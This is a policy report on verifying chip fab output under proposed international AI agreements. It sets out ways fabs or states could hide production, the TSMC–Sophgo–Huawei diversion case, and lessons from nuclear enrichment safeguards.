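# How inspectors could confirm that a declared chip fab makes only the chips it declares

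## What would a foundry have to declare, and how does it make a chip?

Computer chips come from factories called fabs, which print circuits onto discs of silicon. Only a few fabs can make the most advanced chips, including those that companies use to train and run large AI systems. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed international agreements under which an outside body would track every new AI chip from the fab to its data centre, so that no government or company could build up a hidden stock. The tracking begins with the number of AI chips the fab reports making. If a known fab makes more than it reports, every later check relies on a total that is too low.

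An undeclared run is production in a declared fab that is missing from or misdescribed in the fab's declaration. The inspectorate is the international or bilateral body that would look for such runs. No inspectorate for chip fabs exists, so the evidence on whether one could succeed comes mostly from how fabs work, from arithmetic, and from industries such as uranium enrichment and chemicals, where inspectors have long faced a similar problem.

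### Foundries and their customers

Most companies that sell advanced AI chips own no fab. Nvidia, the American firm that designs the vast majority of them, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan, and the largest in mainland China is SMIC. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which by their estimate only two or three plants can run. A process is a fixed recipe of steps and machine settings, and "five-nanometre" is the name of a generation rather than a measurement. They allow for an exception in China, where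 a domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips.

A foundry fills its fab with orders from many customers at once, because its machines are so expensive that idle hours cost a great deal. A process that suits an AI chip also suits the main processor of a phone or a server, so the same machine may print a phone chip in the morning and an AI chip in the afternoon. Operators switch between the two by loading a different pattern and a different list of settings. This makes an inspector's work harder, because the building, machines and raw material are much the same whether or not a chip would be tracked under an agreement.

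### From design file to packaged chip

Production begins when the customer's engineers hand over a file that describes the circuit as a stack of flat patterns, which they have checked against the foundry's rules. A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry or to an outside supplier, turns the patterns into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs several dozen of these plates, called a mask set. A set costs millions of dollars, but the fab can print thousands of wafers from it, so a list of approved designs does not limit how many chips the fab makes from each design.

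The raw material is the wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick, which fabs buy from specialist suppliers. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and fabs state their capacity in wafer starts per month. Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry each lot from machine to machine in a sealed plastic pod called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). Software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) assigns each lot to its next machine and records every step.

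Each layer then takes shape through a cycle of operations:

1. One machine lays a thin film over the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist.
2. A lithography scanner projects the pattern of one photomask onto the resist. It prints a small rectangle at a time and steps across the wafer until it has covered the whole surface.
3. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern behind. An etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
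4. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Measuring tools check the result before the next layer begins.

The fab builds the transistors first, then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. For the finest layers of the newest chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and takes roughly two to three months. A fab therefore always holds a large stock of unfinished wafers, called work in progress, and most of the wafers it completes in June were started in March or April.

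When the last layer is done, a tester presses fine probes against each die, the piece of the wafer that will become one chip, and marks the dies that fail. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A saw or a laser then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging, where machines mount each one on a base that connects it to a circuit board. For an AI chip, the packager also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other firms' fabs, beside the die. Some foundries package the dies themselves, and others send them to a contractor called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company).

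### The model fab

A model fab, invented to illustrate the quantities, starts 30,000 wafers a month. It prints 800-square-millimetre AI dies on 10,000 of them and phone and server chips for other customers on the other 20,000. The die size is realistic for AI because it almost fills the largest rectangle a standard scanner can print at once, 26 by 33 millimetres.

How many such dies fit on a wafer? A first estimate divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. With a radius r of 150 millimetres and a die area A of 800 square millimetres, πr²/A comes to 70,686/800, or about 88. But the dies are rectangles and the wafer is round, so some of them hang over the edge. A common correction subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die:

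dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

The circumference is 942 millimetres and the diagonal is √1,600, or 40 millimetres, so about 24 dies are lost at the edge. That leaves 64.8, which rounds down to 64 because a partial die is useless. These are candidate dies, complete rectangles that may or may not work. A real layout could hold a few more or fewer, because the formula ignores the die's exact proportions and the narrow lanes where the saw cuts.

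The number of chips that work depends on the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. The model fab has a density of 0.10, and a standard formula gives a yield of about 45 percent at that density. The remaining figures follow by multiplication, assuming every lot is full.

| Quantity | Model fab |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month, all products | 30,000 (1,200 lots) |
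| Wafer starts per month, AI die | 10,000 (400 lots) |
| AI wafers in progress at any time | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Candidate AI dies per wafer | 64 |
| Working AI dies per wafer | about 29 |
| Working AI dies per month | about 288,000 |

### What the proposals would require

Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement covers chip production. The agreement's technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or might be making them, and each new chip would be monitored until it was installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring would start at fabrication and extend to memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible, production would have to stop until the technical body accepted the tracking arrangements. Another paragraph would let the executive council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year,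 which would depend on honest production figures.

Even a small hidden quantity of chips could matter, because other articles of the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to sit in a declared facility. The H100, a chip from 2022, has a die about as large as the model fab's, so a single undeclared wafer, with about 29 working dies, could supply a cluster above that limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the scale above which the draft would prohibit training. If each hidden die matched an H100, one undeclared lot of 25 wafers would supply about 720 of them and cut the two years to about sixteen days. In practice it would take longer, because the cheater would still need memory and packaging for every die and would lose some efficiency in linking them. Even so, one lot is a four-hundredth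 of the model fab's monthly AI production, so detecting its diversion would be demanding for any inspectorate.

Article VI does not specify how inspectors would find such a lot. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the definitions of an AI chip and a production facility to annexes they have not written. They also give differing assessments of how easily an inspector could recognise an AI chip. When they compare their article with a 1987 missile treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a factory, they concede that a chip's function is hard to discern from its outward characteristics. In their notes on the same article, they argue that AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips made with the same processes because AI chips have large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

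That second argument works better for a finished product than for a wafer inside a fab. The packager adds the memory later, and the circuits are microscopic and incomplete for most of the two to three months of fabrication. An inspector who opened a pod could at least tell a wafer with 64 large rectangles from one with several hundred small ones. But some chips for network switches are as large as AI dies, so size alone would not identify an AI chip. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proved infeasible, but they acknowledge that someone would still have to confirm that the fabs left open were making only other kinds of chip.

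Inspectors of a declared fab need to check that it makes no more than a maximum number of chips and that it makes only authorised designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both as possible purposes of inspection, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways to check each. Inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make, and the presence of EUV scanners would indicate what kind of chips. They could also sample chips, perhaps midway through production, and look for any governance mechanisms that an agreement requires in the hardware.

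Counting machines sets only a loose limit on how many chips a fab could make. Suppose inspectors counted the model fab's machines and correctly concluded that it could start 30,000 wafers a month. If every wafer carried the AI die, the fab would produce about 864,000 working dies, three times what it declares. The count would rule out only output above that figure. In a table, Wasil and colleagues list one evasion technique for fab inspections, which is concealing unauthorised manufacturing capabilities. That describes a hidden machine or production line better than it describes extra wafers run on machines the inspectors have already counted.

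*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closer to addressing undeclared runs, but only in one row of an appendix. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea's feasibility as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to put in place. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, and they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rating is best read as a quick judgement that inspection needs no new invention, and the row gives no estimate of how large a run the inspectors would miss.

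*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found fab inspections in only three and some form of chip production tracking in six. MIRI's draft is not among the three, presumably because it leaves the monitoring methods open. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking, controls on transfers and the power to halt production would together be enough, for now, to keep new chips under control, because so few companies can make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. Their argument is strong against a secret fab, which would need equipment that few companies sell. For a known fab, it assumes that tracking catches every AI chip at fabrication, which would not hold if the fab made an undeclared run.

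In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) study a different threat in the manufacturing chain, which is that someone tampers with a chip between design and delivery. They conclude that no single technique protects sufficiently against this and recommend several layers of checks carried out by neutral third parties.

Governments are nowhere near negotiating such details, and no agreement requires a fab to declare its output or admit an inspector. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears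 in no written statement. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the dialogue might produce a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect it to lead to comprehensive AI governance.

The contents of a declaration are therefore undecided, although the production process suggests most of the entries. For each month, a foundry would have to state which mask sets it used, for which customers, and how many wafers it started on each. It would also have to state its work in progress at the beginning and end of the month, how many wafers it scrapped and finished, how many dies passed their tests, and where it sent those dies. Each of these figures is weak evidence by itself. A foundry that reported only working dies could understate its yield and keep the undeclared dies, and one that reported only wafer starts would not reveal what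 it had printed on the wafers. The declaration would also have to cover the phone and server chips, since a foundry could record an undeclared AI run under another product's name. If the model fab declared only its 10,000 AI wafers, inspectors would not see two thirds of its production.

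## How could a declared fab make chips it does not declare?

The warehouse logs each blank wafer on arrival, a planner releases it into production as a wafer start, the manufacturing execution system (MES) logs each step, the test floor counts the working dies, and the shipping office records where they went. A fab that made undeclared chips would have to falsify some of these records, and which ones would depend on the method it used. There are at least seven methods. Six require someone inside the fab to lie, and the seventh requires a customer to lie. Only the seventh has a well-documented example, so the account of the other six is reasoning from how fabs work.

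### Hidden chips on the production line

The simplest way is for the fab to run extra wafers of a design it has already declared. The masks, machine settings and test programme already exist, and an extra lot looks ordinary to floor staff. The fab would have to understate its blank wafer deliveries, wafer starts, test counts and shipments, and remove the lot from whatever MES data it gives inspectors. Planners, database administrators, and warehouse and shipping staff would probably have to know. One extra lot a month, or about 720 working AI dies, would barely change the model fab's totals. Inspectors could look for a mismatch between the blanks delivered and the wafers accounted for, or for more machine time than the declared production requires. If the fab were already full, the extra lot would displace a declared one, and the fab would have to explain the shortfall.

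A fab could avoid the mismatch in wafers by printing an undeclared design under a declared product's name. Suppose the model fab put AI dies on 1,000 of the 20,000 wafers booked as phone and server chips. Its total would still be 30,000 starts, and it would gain about 29,000 working AI dies. It would have to falsify the product name on each of those lots, the test results and the shipment records for phone chips that never existed. The phone company would notice missing chips unless it was part of the scheme or had never placed the order. If the hidden design were new, the mask shop and the engineers who prepare designs for production would also have to know, because a new chip needs its own masks, test programme and trial runs. An inspector who looked at the wafers could see that the dies were the wrong size, unless the fab had chosen a cover product with an equally large die, such as a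 network switch chip.

The hidden chip could also share a mask with a declared one. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one mask set for trial production, because this spreads the cost. The model fab's AI die is too big to share a mask, because it leaves almost no room for anything else. But some processors consist of several smaller dies, called chiplets, which the packager joins together. If a mask normally held eight phone dies of 100 square millimetres, the fab could replace two of them with one AI chiplet of 200. Each wafer has room for about 60 complete prints of the mask, so it would carry about 60 hidden chiplets, equal in area to 15 of the model fab's AI dies. The fab would have to falsify the mask layout and the number of phone dies per wafer. The phone company would receive a quarter fewer chips from each wafer, so the fab would also have to mislead it or get its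 cooperation. The chiplet's pattern would be on the mask and on every wafer printed with it, where inspectors could find it with a microscope and an accurate copy of the layout.

### Hidden chips that leave as waste or unfinished work

A fab can declare its wafer counts and masks truthfully and still hide chips by recording working dies as failures and shipping them out with the rejects. The model fab makes about 640,000 candidate AI dies a month and rejects about 352,000 of them, so the hidden dies would be mixed in with many real failures. Each percentage point by which it understated its yield would let it hide 6,400 dies a month, though how far it could plausibly understate yield depends on yield figures. The test engineers and the people who handle scrap would have to know. Inspectors could retest some of the rejects and watch the fab destroy the rest. They would also need a rule for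 dies with a few faulty circuits, because chip companies often switch off the faulty parts and sell the dies as slower products.

Fabs also run wafers that no customer will buy, to try out a new recipe, check a repaired machine or test a new design. A fab could book real production as one of these research or engineering lots and record that it later destroyed the wafers. Only the lot's stated purpose and fate would be false. Odd designs, unusual routes through the machines and missing sales records are normal for engineering lots, so few people would find them suspicious. The engineers who ran the lot and whoever took the dies for packaging would have to know. If the model fab misused 1 percent of its monthly wafer starts this way, or 300 wafers, it would get about 8,600 working AI dies a month. Inspectors could guard against this by counting engineering wafers like any others, taking samples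 from them and keeping them in view until the fab destroys them.

A wafer might also leave before it is finished. Only the transistors and the finest wiring need the fab's best machines, so an older plant could add the coarser layers above them. The declared fab would record the missing wafers as scrapped or still in progress, and with 20,000 to 30,000 unfinished AI wafers in stock, one missing lot would be about a thousandth of the total. Engineers at both plants would have to know about the transfer, because the second plant must align its patterns with the layers already on the wafers and keep the wafers clean, and mistakes in either would ruin them. Security researchers consider divided production practical enough to use deliberately. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation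 agency, lists "split manufacturing" among the protections for chip designs. A second foundry adds the upper wiring so that the first never sees the whole circuit. Inspectors could detect secret transfers by counting unfinished wafers and checking what leaves the fab.

The last way does not require anyone at the fab to lie. A customer gives the foundry false information about what a chip does or who will use it, and the foundry makes the chip and accurately records its production under the false description.

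| Pathway | Records that must be false | Who must know | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wafers of a declared design | Blank-wafer stock, wafer starts, MES log, test counts, shipments | Planners, database administrators, warehouse and shipping staff | Material balance of wafers; estimates from machine use |
| Undeclared design under a declared name | Product name, test results, shipments; mask register if the design is new | Production and test engineers, the cover product's customer; the mask shop if the design is new | Comparison of wafers and masks with registered designs |
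| Extra dies on a shared mask | Mask layout, declared dies per wafer | Mask shop, layout and test engineers, perhaps the other customer | Examination of masks and wafers |
| Working dies written off as scrap | Test results, scrap log | Test engineers, scrap handlers | Yield comparisons, retests of rejects, witnessed destruction |
| Production booked as engineering lots | Purpose and fate of the lot | Engineers, whoever packages the dies | Sampling, custody until destruction |
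| Wafers finished elsewhere | Work in progress, scrap log, shipments | Shipping staff, engineers at both plants | Counts of unfinished wafers, checks at exits |
| Customer who lies to the foundry | The customer's statement of function or user | The customer only | Design review, customer checks, teardown of finished products |

A cheating fab could combine these methods. For example, if it booked extra wafers as engineering lots, it would not need to falsify its records of blank wafers, because every blank would have a declared use.

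### A fab that cheats on its own account

How likely any of this is depends on who wants the chips. A foundry acting alone would be cheating for money, and it would have to deceive its customers, its auditors and its own government as well as the inspectorate. Hardware security researchers have studied part of this problem for years under the name overbuilding, in which a foundry makes more of a customer's chip than the customer ordered and sells the surplus. *Hardware Security* (Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2013), a survey of such threats, describes a foundry that overbuilds a chip or steals the design by extracting it from the layout file. It also describes defective chips leaking out of a test facility after the tester had discarded them. A fab would use the same physical route for good dies disguised as scrap.

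There are reasons to take overbuilding seriously, but little published evidence of how often it happens. Rostami and colleagues cite no case of a foundry caught doing it, and they call most evaluations of the defences "informal and anecdotal". Sisejkovic and colleagues assume an untrustworthy foundry rather than showing that one exists, because their "zero-trust" model treats any contact between a design and an outside company as a weakness. They acknowledge that nobody has reported a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, outside the laboratory. Overbuilding would be harder to notice than a Trojan, since a surplus chip is made with the same masks as a legitimate one and works just as well. The lack of cases could therefore mean that foundries rarely overbuild or that they rarely get caught. Commercial incentives make the first explanation more likely for large foundries,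 because their business depends on customers trusting them with designs, and a few thousand stolen chips would hardly make up for losing a major customer.

Much of this research assumes that the designer wants to catch the foundry cheating. Its technical defences, such as circuits that stay locked until the designer supplies a key, rely on the two having opposing interests. Under an AI agreement, the designer could instead help the foundry hide production. For example, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them, so giving Huawei the key would not stop the two companies from hiding production they both wanted.

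### A state that orders a fab to cheat

A government could hide chip production much more effectively than a dishonest company could. It could direct the packager, the memory maker and the data centre to cooperate, produce customs papers and electricity bills that matched the false declaration, and prosecute any employee who spoke to inspectors. Many people must know about the hidden chips, which makes secrecy hard for a company but easier for a state with a secrecy law. Employee interviews, which Scher and Thiergart proposed for fabs, would therefore lose much of their value. Inspectors would do better with evidence outside the government's control, such as the wafers and masks themselves or the sales records of foreign suppliers.

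There have been no declarations yet, so there is no record of a government falsifying one. Governments do influence what fabs make. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first. Rationing is open industrial policy and not evidence of cheating, but officials who decide whose chips a fab makes could order a hidden run through the same channels.

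### A fab that a customer deceives: TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In the best-documented diversion of AI chips from a foundry, the foundry, TSMC, did not know what it was making, as far as the public evidence shows. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs the Ascend AI chips, in September 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. According to two unnamed people interviewed by Reuters, whose account TechSpot relayed, Huawei then gave its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was still allowed to buy from TSMC, and Sophgo passed the design on to TSMC. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and that the dies reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

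Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, disputes this and said it had no direct business relationship with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that the company also investigated internally and sent the findings to TSMC to clear itself.

The discovery came from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to see how they work. In 2024 it opened an Ascend 910B, which observers then regarded as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company, and found a die that TSMC had made, although some earlier reports had credited SMIC. The Japan Times (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing and that TSMC notified the Commerce Department. Li, however, reported in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*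 that TSMC said it had alerted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for something that resembled the Ascend processor. The two accounts leave it unclear whether TSMC had its own doubts before TechInsights contacted it. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo.

A year later the same method turned up more of the dies. TechInsights took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies in those too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A teardown can establish where a die came from, but it cannot establish how many others exist, so the estimates of the total come from elsewhere:

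- Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.
- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the figure above 2.9 million.
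- The House committee's 2025 letter gave "nearly three million", with a Reuters article as its source.

These figures are probably not fully independent, and none is a published TSMC count. A total near 2.9 million would equal about ten months of the model fab's AI production, although the Ascend die is a different size from the model fab's. Huawei stockpiled the dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that it shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that both numbers would be much lower without the TSMC dies because SMIC was still struggling to increase production.

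The Commerce Department opened an investigation of TSMC. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the wafers were worth about $500 million, which implies a maximum fine near $1 billion. It wrote then that TSMC "is being fined", but in August 2026 the House committee was still calling the penalty "potential". The government moved faster on regulation. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that advanced chips are restricted unless an approved party attests otherwise, and it revised the rule in November 2026. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still obtains network switch chips and server processors from TSMC through other shell companies, but they published no proof. TSMC does not promise that diversion has ended. It said in its annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits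 its visibility" into who uses its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

According to public accounts, TSMC's production records were accurate except for the customer's identity and possibly the description of the chip. TSMC started the wafers, printed them from masks made for that order, tested or shipped them, and invoiced a real company. Inspectors who compared the number of blank wafers with the number of finished ones would have found none missing, and the yield would have been normal. TSMC's database presumably still contains the exact number of dies, which outsiders have had to estimate.

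Under an international agreement, it would matter a great deal whether Sophgo had lied about the chip or only about who would use it. If it had declared an AI chip and lied only about the user, the dies would have entered the tracking system, and inspectors would have noticed when they failed to arrive at Sophgo's declared data centre. If it had described the die as some other kind of processor, the dies might never have entered the system. Either lie was possible at the time. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas wrote that foundries had found it very hard to detect customers who misrepresented a chip's performance, and had relied on what the designers told them. But a foundry holds the complete layout of every chip it prints, so someone with the right and a reason to compare Sophgo's layout with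 a known Ascend die might have noticed the resemblance before production began.

The teardown happened only after TSMC had made a very large number of dies, and it was possible only because TechInsights obtained a finished Ascend processor. If a government kept its undeclared chips inside its own data centres, there would be none on the market to take apart.

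## How do inspectors police commercial uranium enrichment plants and chemical factories?

Two international bodies already look for undeclared production inside declared factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects plants that enrich uranium for power stations, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Both deal with legal businesses that guard trade secrets and own equipment a government could use to make weapons. A fab under an AI agreement would be in a similar position.

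### Three ways to misuse an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with about 4 percent uranium-235. An enrichment plant reaches that level by heating uranium hexafluoride until it turns into gas and spinning the gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the operator pipes many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. Steel cylinders bring in natural uranium, the feed, and take away the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, or tails.

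Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and anything richer counts as highly enriched. Bomb-makers want about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce it if the operator connects cascades in series or runs the product through again. Most of the effort comes early, as Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed*, point out: going from 3.5 to 90 percent takes only about a third of the work of starting from natural uranium. Boyer and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA, list three violations that inspectors worry about:

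- Diversion: the operator removes declared uranium, most usefully the enriched product, and hides the loss.
- Undeclared feed: the operator brings in uranium the inspectors have never seen, enriches it to the usual level and takes the extra product away.
- Over-enrichment: the operator enriches uranium above the declared level, in the worst case to weapons grade.

Each of these has a counterpart in a fab. Diversion resembles writing off working dies as scrap, using undeclared feed resembles running extra wafers of a declared design, and over-enrichment resembles making AI chips and declaring them as phone chips.

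Over-enriching uranium for a bomb would take only a small fraction of a large plant's capacity. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work, and a Los Alamos National Laboratory rule of thumb is that a capacity of about 5 tonnes a year is enough to enrich natural uranium to 90 percent for roughly one bomb annually. The large commercial plant that Boyer and colleagues use as their example has a capacity of 3,000 tonnes a year, 600 times as much.

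### How much uranium the inspectors must not miss

An inspectorate has to decide how small a loss it will try to catch. The IAEA's threshold is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a state would need for a first bomb. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors at enrichment plants should detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium within a year, and the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. The deadline is shorter for highly enriched uranium because it can go into a weapon fairly quickly, while the other forms need more enrichment first.

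Critics consider these thresholds too generous. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a technically skilled state could make a one-kiloton weapon from 2.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, about a tenth of the IAEA's figure, and a twenty-kiloton weapon from 5 kilograms.

To find out whether any uranium is missing, inspectors draw up a material balance, normally for a period of one year:

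MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF is "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what left, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF is never exactly zero, even when no uranium has been diverted, because scales and laboratories make errors and some uranium stays behind in pipes, traps and waste. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard error of the balance and treat a shortfall as a sign of diversion only when it exceeds three times that error.

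Boyer and colleagues apply this to their 3,000-tonne plant, assuming a measurement error of 0.2 percent, the smallest the IAEA expects at any plant that handles uranium in bulk. On a year's enriched product, that error is about 0.7 of a significant quantity, or some 50 kilograms of uranium-235. The alarm would go off at about 1.9 significant quantities, or some 140 kilograms. An operator who stole exactly that much would still have an even chance of escaping detection, because random errors would push the measured loss below the alarm level half the time. The error grows with the size of the plant but the amount needed for a bomb does not, so the balance is less able to detect the theft of a bomb's worth of uranium at larger plants.

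The balance also depends on figures the operator supplies, so inspectors measure some of the cylinders themselves. The example plant fills 354 product cylinders a year, and Boyer and colleagues calculate that inspectors should check 103 for a 50 percent chance of catching a diversion. A full cylinder holds a little less than a significant quantity, so a thief would have to empty at least two to get that much. Inspectors who check 103 cylinders skip the other 251, so the chance that they skip both of the emptied ones is (251/354)², or about one half.

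Inspectors can easily spot an empty cylinder, but not one missing 1 percent of its contents. Their portable scale is accurate to between 1 and 5 percent, according to Durst and colleagues, while the operator's own scale should be accurate to about 0.01 percent. Inspectors can measure the enrichment from outside with a gamma-ray detector, but only with an error of several percent. To catch someone who skims a little from many cylinders, they need to send gas samples to a laboratory, and the results can take months. Inspectors visit either every month on a schedule or three to six times a year at short notice. Once a year they also verify the whole stock, which at a large plant can take ten inspectors five working days.

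### Inside the centrifuge halls

A material balance can miss over-enrichment, because the operator could enrich a small amount of declared uranium to weapons grade and account for the rest with false figures. Inspectors therefore wanted to see how the cascades were connected, but operators did not want foreigners studying their centrifuges. Six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which reported in 1983. The compromise let inspectors into the cascade halls, but only for a limited number of unannounced visits.

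Durst and colleagues describe how the arrangement worked in 2009. Inspectors made between 4 and 14 such visits a year. Fourteen visits a year, or just over one a month, matches the goal of detecting highly enriched uranium within a month. Inspectors typically expected to be inside the hall within two hours of telling the national authorities. They looked for unreported equipment for feeding or withdrawing gas, traced the pipes to see whether anyone had reconnected the cascades, and took measurements from the pipes. They also compared the hall with reference photographs, kept at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities had sealed. They did not need to see the rotors or bearings, which the operator kept inside the centrifuge casings.

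Operators or governments did not normally permit cameras in the centrifuge halls, and they seldom let inspectors take gas samples there. Inspectors used temporary cameras elsewhere, mainly to watch cylinders move to and from the process during the annual stocktaking. They also put metal seals on cylinders they had already measured, so they would not have to measure them again. If a seal was broken, inspectors could no longer be sure of the cylinder's contents.

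The 1983 approach did not address undeclared feed. If the operator brought in extra uranium and left both it and the resulting product out of the records, the declared material would still balance. Boyer and colleagues describe the IAEA's later remedy, which combined random inspections with an electronic "mailbox". The operator records each cylinder movement in the mailbox as it happens and cannot alter the entry afterwards. Inspectors arrive without warning and compare the latest entries with the cylinders on the floor. An operator who wants to hide a cylinder has to leave it out of the mailbox before knowing whether inspectors will come that day. Boyer and colleagues report that an IAEA trial at a plant in Gronau, Germany, was successful.

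Instruments that run without an inspector present could cover more of the plant. By 2009 the IAEA had one, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor, which showed only whether highly enriched uranium was flowing through a product pipe, but few plants used it. The agency later developed an online enrichment monitor, which it first installed at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016. This monitor determines the enrichment level by using a detector on the pipe to count gamma rays from uranium-235, and pressure and temperature sensors to estimate how much gas is present.

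Boyer and colleagues estimated that such instruments could save labour by cutting the laboratory samples at the example plant from 109 a year to 15. Inspectors would combine an advanced enrichment monitor with the operator's own scales, after confirming that no one had tampered with the readings. Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer's *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* simulated a system that weighed everything entering and leaving a plant in real time, using load cells or similar sensors. The system detected both diversion scenarios they tried, but they had not tested it on real equipment.

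### What swipe samples found in Iran

Swipe sampling is probably the inspectors' best tool for detecting over-enrichment. Small amounts of gas escape when operators connect and disconnect cylinders, and the uranium settles nearby as microscopic particles. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the proportion of uranium-235 in individual particles. The operator cannot easily clean away every particle, and even one enriched above the declared level can be evidence that the declaration is false.

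In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them. Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to 60 percent there, but swipes taken the next day contained particles of up to 83.7 percent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the process, and by May the IAEA had no further questions for the time being. The visit and the swipes worked as intended, but the particles showed only that uranium of that enrichment existed, not how much there was or whether anyone meant to make it.

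Particles can also last for years. The IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors visited three undeclared Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium at all three. It did not ask to visit a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleaned and levelled the site too thoroughly for a visit to be useful.

Tools like these can keep up only if the host allows enough visits. According to Murphy's 2024 Reuters report, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*, Fordow was increasing its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent from between 5 and 7 kilograms a month to at least 35. Thirty-five kilograms contain about 21 kilograms of uranium-235, so the plant would produce most of a significant quantity every month. Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections.

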